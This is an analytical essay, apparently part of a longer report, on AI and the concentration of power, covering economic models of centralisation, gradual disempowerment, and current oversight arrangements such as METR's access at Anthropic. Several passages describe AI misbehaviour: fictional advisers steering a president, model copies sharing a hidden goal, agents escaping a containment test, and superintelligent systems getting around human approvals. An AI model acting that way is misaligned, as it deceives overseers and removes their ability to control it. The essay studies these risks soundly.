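The need for human workers is another obstacle. As long as AI systems need people for some tasks, each person's work becomes more valuable, so companies might hire more people for a time. This obstacle would shrink as AI systems took over the remaining tasks.

Companies could also use AI for oversight. Thousands of AI auditors could read every log and report suspicious orders, which no human team could do. But their independence would depend on who trained them. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional scenario in which a company called Apex supplies the AI advisers to the council that governs all American AI development. When the president tries to block a merger that Apex wants, the advisers predict economic collapse, and the attempt fails.

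These arguments show that AI could remove one important obstacle to concentration, but not that the other obstacles will fail. Some of their steps, such as a runaway lead from automated research, are guesses about systems nobody has built.

### When central control is more efficient

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, model how AI might change this.

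Suppose a chain has a headquarters and two cafés, each with its own manager, and the three must decide who owns the cafés. A manager who owns her café has more reason to invest effort in it, because she could still run it if she fell out with headquarters. But headquarters can coordinate the cafés only if it owns both. The model describes this trade-off with two numbers:

- λ is the factor by which coordinating the cafés multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort.
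- α is the fraction of that value, without coordination, that she could obtain on her own.

If a manager's knowledge of local tastes exists only in her head, she should own the café. Headquarters can do nothing useful with the building without her, so central ownership would weaken her incentives and gain nothing. If AI can record what she knows and send it to headquarters, coordination becomes possible. Apart from a term that is the same in both cases, her reward for extra effort is then proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and to 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Multiplying both by six shows that central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

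λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more efficient.

AI can also increase K, the number of cafés that headquarters can keep track of at once. For a chain of N similar cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

With ten cafés and α = 0.2, coordination would have to multiply the value of effort by more than 6.2 if headquarters could follow only two cafés, but by only about 1.25 if it could follow all ten.

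Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recognise that the same technology could instead help the managers by giving them knowledge that only headquarters used to have. Local control also keeps its advantages where situations are rare and data is scarce, where decisions can't wait for a distant computer, or where the law requires a human to decide.

As early evidence, they cite Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used a central computer system to tell each shop when to bake and when to hand out free samples. They also report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. But much of that rise came before modern AI, and market share doesn't show who makes the decisions inside a company.

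The arrangement that produces the most for the chain and its managers in the model may not be the safest for everybody else. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the political danger depends less on centralisation than on whether powerful organisations are accountable. But they also describe how a company that dominates its industry can lobby governments and shape what the public reads, and both would help it weaken the forums that judge it.

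### Three kinds of AI concentration

People who say that AI is becoming concentrated may mean that few organisations develop the best models, that few own the computers and sell the services, or that one agent decides what all the systems do. Any of these can happen without the others.

The supply and ownership of AI hardware are already very concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the value of AI chips sold in early 2026, so the concentration index for that market was at least 0.69. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. But Nvidia's share of chip sales does not let it decide what a hospital asks its AI system to do.

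Control over what the systems do is more spread out, because millions of users give them different tasks. But each user mostly influences the outcomes of their own tasks, while a developer can influence all those outcomes at once by changing the model. Users' control therefore depends partly on the developer choosing not to override it.

The distinction matters because the two dangers call for different remedies. If a few people own and can control the leading AI systems, the main worries are that they will misuse the systems or entrench themselves. A government could respond by removing an executive or breaking up a company. If a single AI system controls what happens, dismissing executives would not help, and the forum holding the system to account would need the power to retrain it or shut it down.

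An AI system with bad goals would also find it harder to take over if people were directing many systems toward different ends. But this protection is weak if most of those people use copies of the same model, because the copies could share a hidden goal whatever tasks their users gave them.

### Losing influence to nobody in particular

People could also lose most of their influence without any one agent gaining control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that these systems need people to function. A state that lives on taxes from its workers has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, and a ruler who depends on soldiers can't treat their families too badly.

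AI could weaken people's influence over both companies and states. Labour receives about 60 percent of American output, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. States might become more like those funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and often give them less say.

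Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to correct the economy, or culture to correct the state, can create new weaknesses. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens could then afford what they need, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

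A concentration index would not detect this process. Suppose 1,000 equally influential companies gradually hand their decisions to 1,000 different AI systems. The index stays at 0.001 while the human managers' influence falls toward zero. Making each company more accountable could speed this up, because shareholders might dismiss an executive who kept human staff at the expense of profits.

The comparison with oil states offers only partial support. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when a state has other sources of money. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its courts, police and oil rigs, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that would not need its citizens for such work. They propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, which would at least show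 whether the process had begun. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### Who should control the most capable systems

One argument for leaving the most capable AI systems with a company is that a company is weaker than the state around it. It has no army, and a government can fine it, break it up or arrest its executives. This is a good reason as long as the government can do without the company. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes and supplied the systems that advised its officials, the government might be unable to punish them.

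Supporters of a state project can reply that citizens can vote out a government but not a chief executive. A single national project would also face no commercial pressure to neglect safety, though it would still face pressure from other countries. But a state already commands the police and the army. If AI systems replaced the people in those services, officials might be able to block any consequence that courts or voters tried to impose. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so.

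A joint international project could prevent any one government from having the final say. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could have vetoed the punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. An AI project would face a similar problem, because the countries with the best systems would have the least reason to share them. The country hosting the computers could also seize them.

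Others would rather have several rival developers. If one tried to take over, the rest could resist, and customers and governments could change suppliers. This protects well against entrenchment, because an aspiring controller would have to overcome every rival, but poorly against the release of a dangerous technology, because one careless developer is enough, as in the unilateralist's curse. People who disagree about whether rivals make the world safer may be worrying about different catastrophes. 80,000 Hours thinks regulation and international agreements could manage the danger of a careless release without a single controller, and adds that a race to become the only controller could itself be dangerous.

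A more sceptical view is that no controller is safe enough, however wise. Even a perfect leader can die, and rivals can depose, deceive or threaten her. They have more to gain from doing so if she controls more. If she has a 3 percent chance each year of losing control to somebody worse, the chance over 20 years is 46 percent. This is a strong argument against creating such a powerful position, since the power may outlast the person trusted with it. It is a weaker argument against having leaders at all, because societies still need somebody to make urgent decisions, such as whether to shut down a dangerous AI system.

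All these positions assume that whoever builds the most capable systems can control them. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, thinks that companies and nations are wrong to expect to control superintelligence. He describes systems that would combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and could run hundreds of times faster than people. Import AI, a newsletter, summarises a later paper in which he argues that such systems would absorb power from people instead of giving it to them. He compares the person in charge to a chief executive who runs at one fiftieth of the company's speed, so that the company goes through almost a year for every week the executive experiences.

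The executive doesn't lose control just because she is slow. If the company had to wait for approval before every important action, it would get less done, but she could still stop it. Aguirre's conclusion requires either that people give up such approvals because waiting holds them back too much, or that the systems find a way around them. Competition makes the first plausible. The Hugging Face incident is a limited example of the second, because agents far short of superintelligence broke out of a test meant to contain them. Taking over a country, however, is much harder than escaping a test. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, considers the more extreme forms of AI empowerment speculative and says more work is needed to show that radical human disempowerment is likely.

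The choice between a company and a state matters a great deal if AI systems would do what their owners wanted. If Aguirre is right that they would not, the choice matters much less, and accountability has to work before anyone builds such a system.

### Current arrangements

No matter who controls an AI company, a forum can hold the company accountable only if the forum can obtain information and impose consequences that the company can't block. Three current arrangements differ widely on these points.

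| Arrangement | Who obtains information | Possible consequences | How a company could avoid them |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its board | Action by the company's own board | Choose a lenient auditor, or ignore a promise that nobody can enforce |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Six outside evaluators with access similar to employees' | A critical public report | Redact certain details, or end a voluntary arrangement |
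| European Union's AI Act | The European Commission | Fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model | Challenge the decision in court, or leave the European market |

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies committed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

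The accord has since gained deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. These deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice, but they carry no penalty. The accord also provides no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so it may be hard to compare the companies' audits.

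A board can dismiss a chief executive, but some executives can prevent it. A committee of Meta's board can advise Mark Zuckerberg, but he holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR provides much better information. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture details. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing what they conceal. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need its permission to publish.

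Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic's final terms for METR are a real improvement, but the two companies still choose who evaluates them. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back, or to work for other companies, may soften its criticism.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and they work for a regulator that can punish it. METR can only publish what it finds. Bad publicity counts as a consequence in Bovens's sense, and it might drive away customers or lead a government to act, but METR can't stop Anthropic from training or using a model.

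The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. It can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, evaluate the models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine these companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the only one of the three arrangements in which somebody outside the company can impose a penalty by law.

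A fine may still be too small to deter the worst misuse. A company with a turnover of €50 billion would pay at most €1.5 billion, while 80,000 Hours suggests that a temporary monopoly on advanced AI could earn trillions of dollars a year. An order to withdraw a model from Europe might not stop a company from using it elsewhere, for example to automate its own research. The Commission can therefore do more about a harmful product than about a company that is gaining power with a model it hasn't released.

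The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will eventually become American law, and Trump has created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says this group will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, but describes the current approach as "self-policing".

Any forum will also have to keep up with the systems it oversees. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* proposes asking which means of review, correction and appeal would grow if an organisation used AI a hundred times as much. It gives the example of the American health insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied with the help of an automated system. At that speed, a doctor could sign 3,000 denials an hour and still be formally responsible for each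 one, but could hardly have considered any of them.

Six evaluators at Anthropic could face the same problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company and that the number of evaluators should grow as its models become more capable. The evaluators could use AI to read more of the records, but they would then need to know that the AI was reliable and independent of Anthropic.

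The evaluators also depend on the company's staff for information. METR has asked AI developers to allow private interviews with employees, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk. Employees can describe decisions nobody wrote down and worries left out of formal reports. If Anthropic automates more of its research, METR will have fewer employees to interview.
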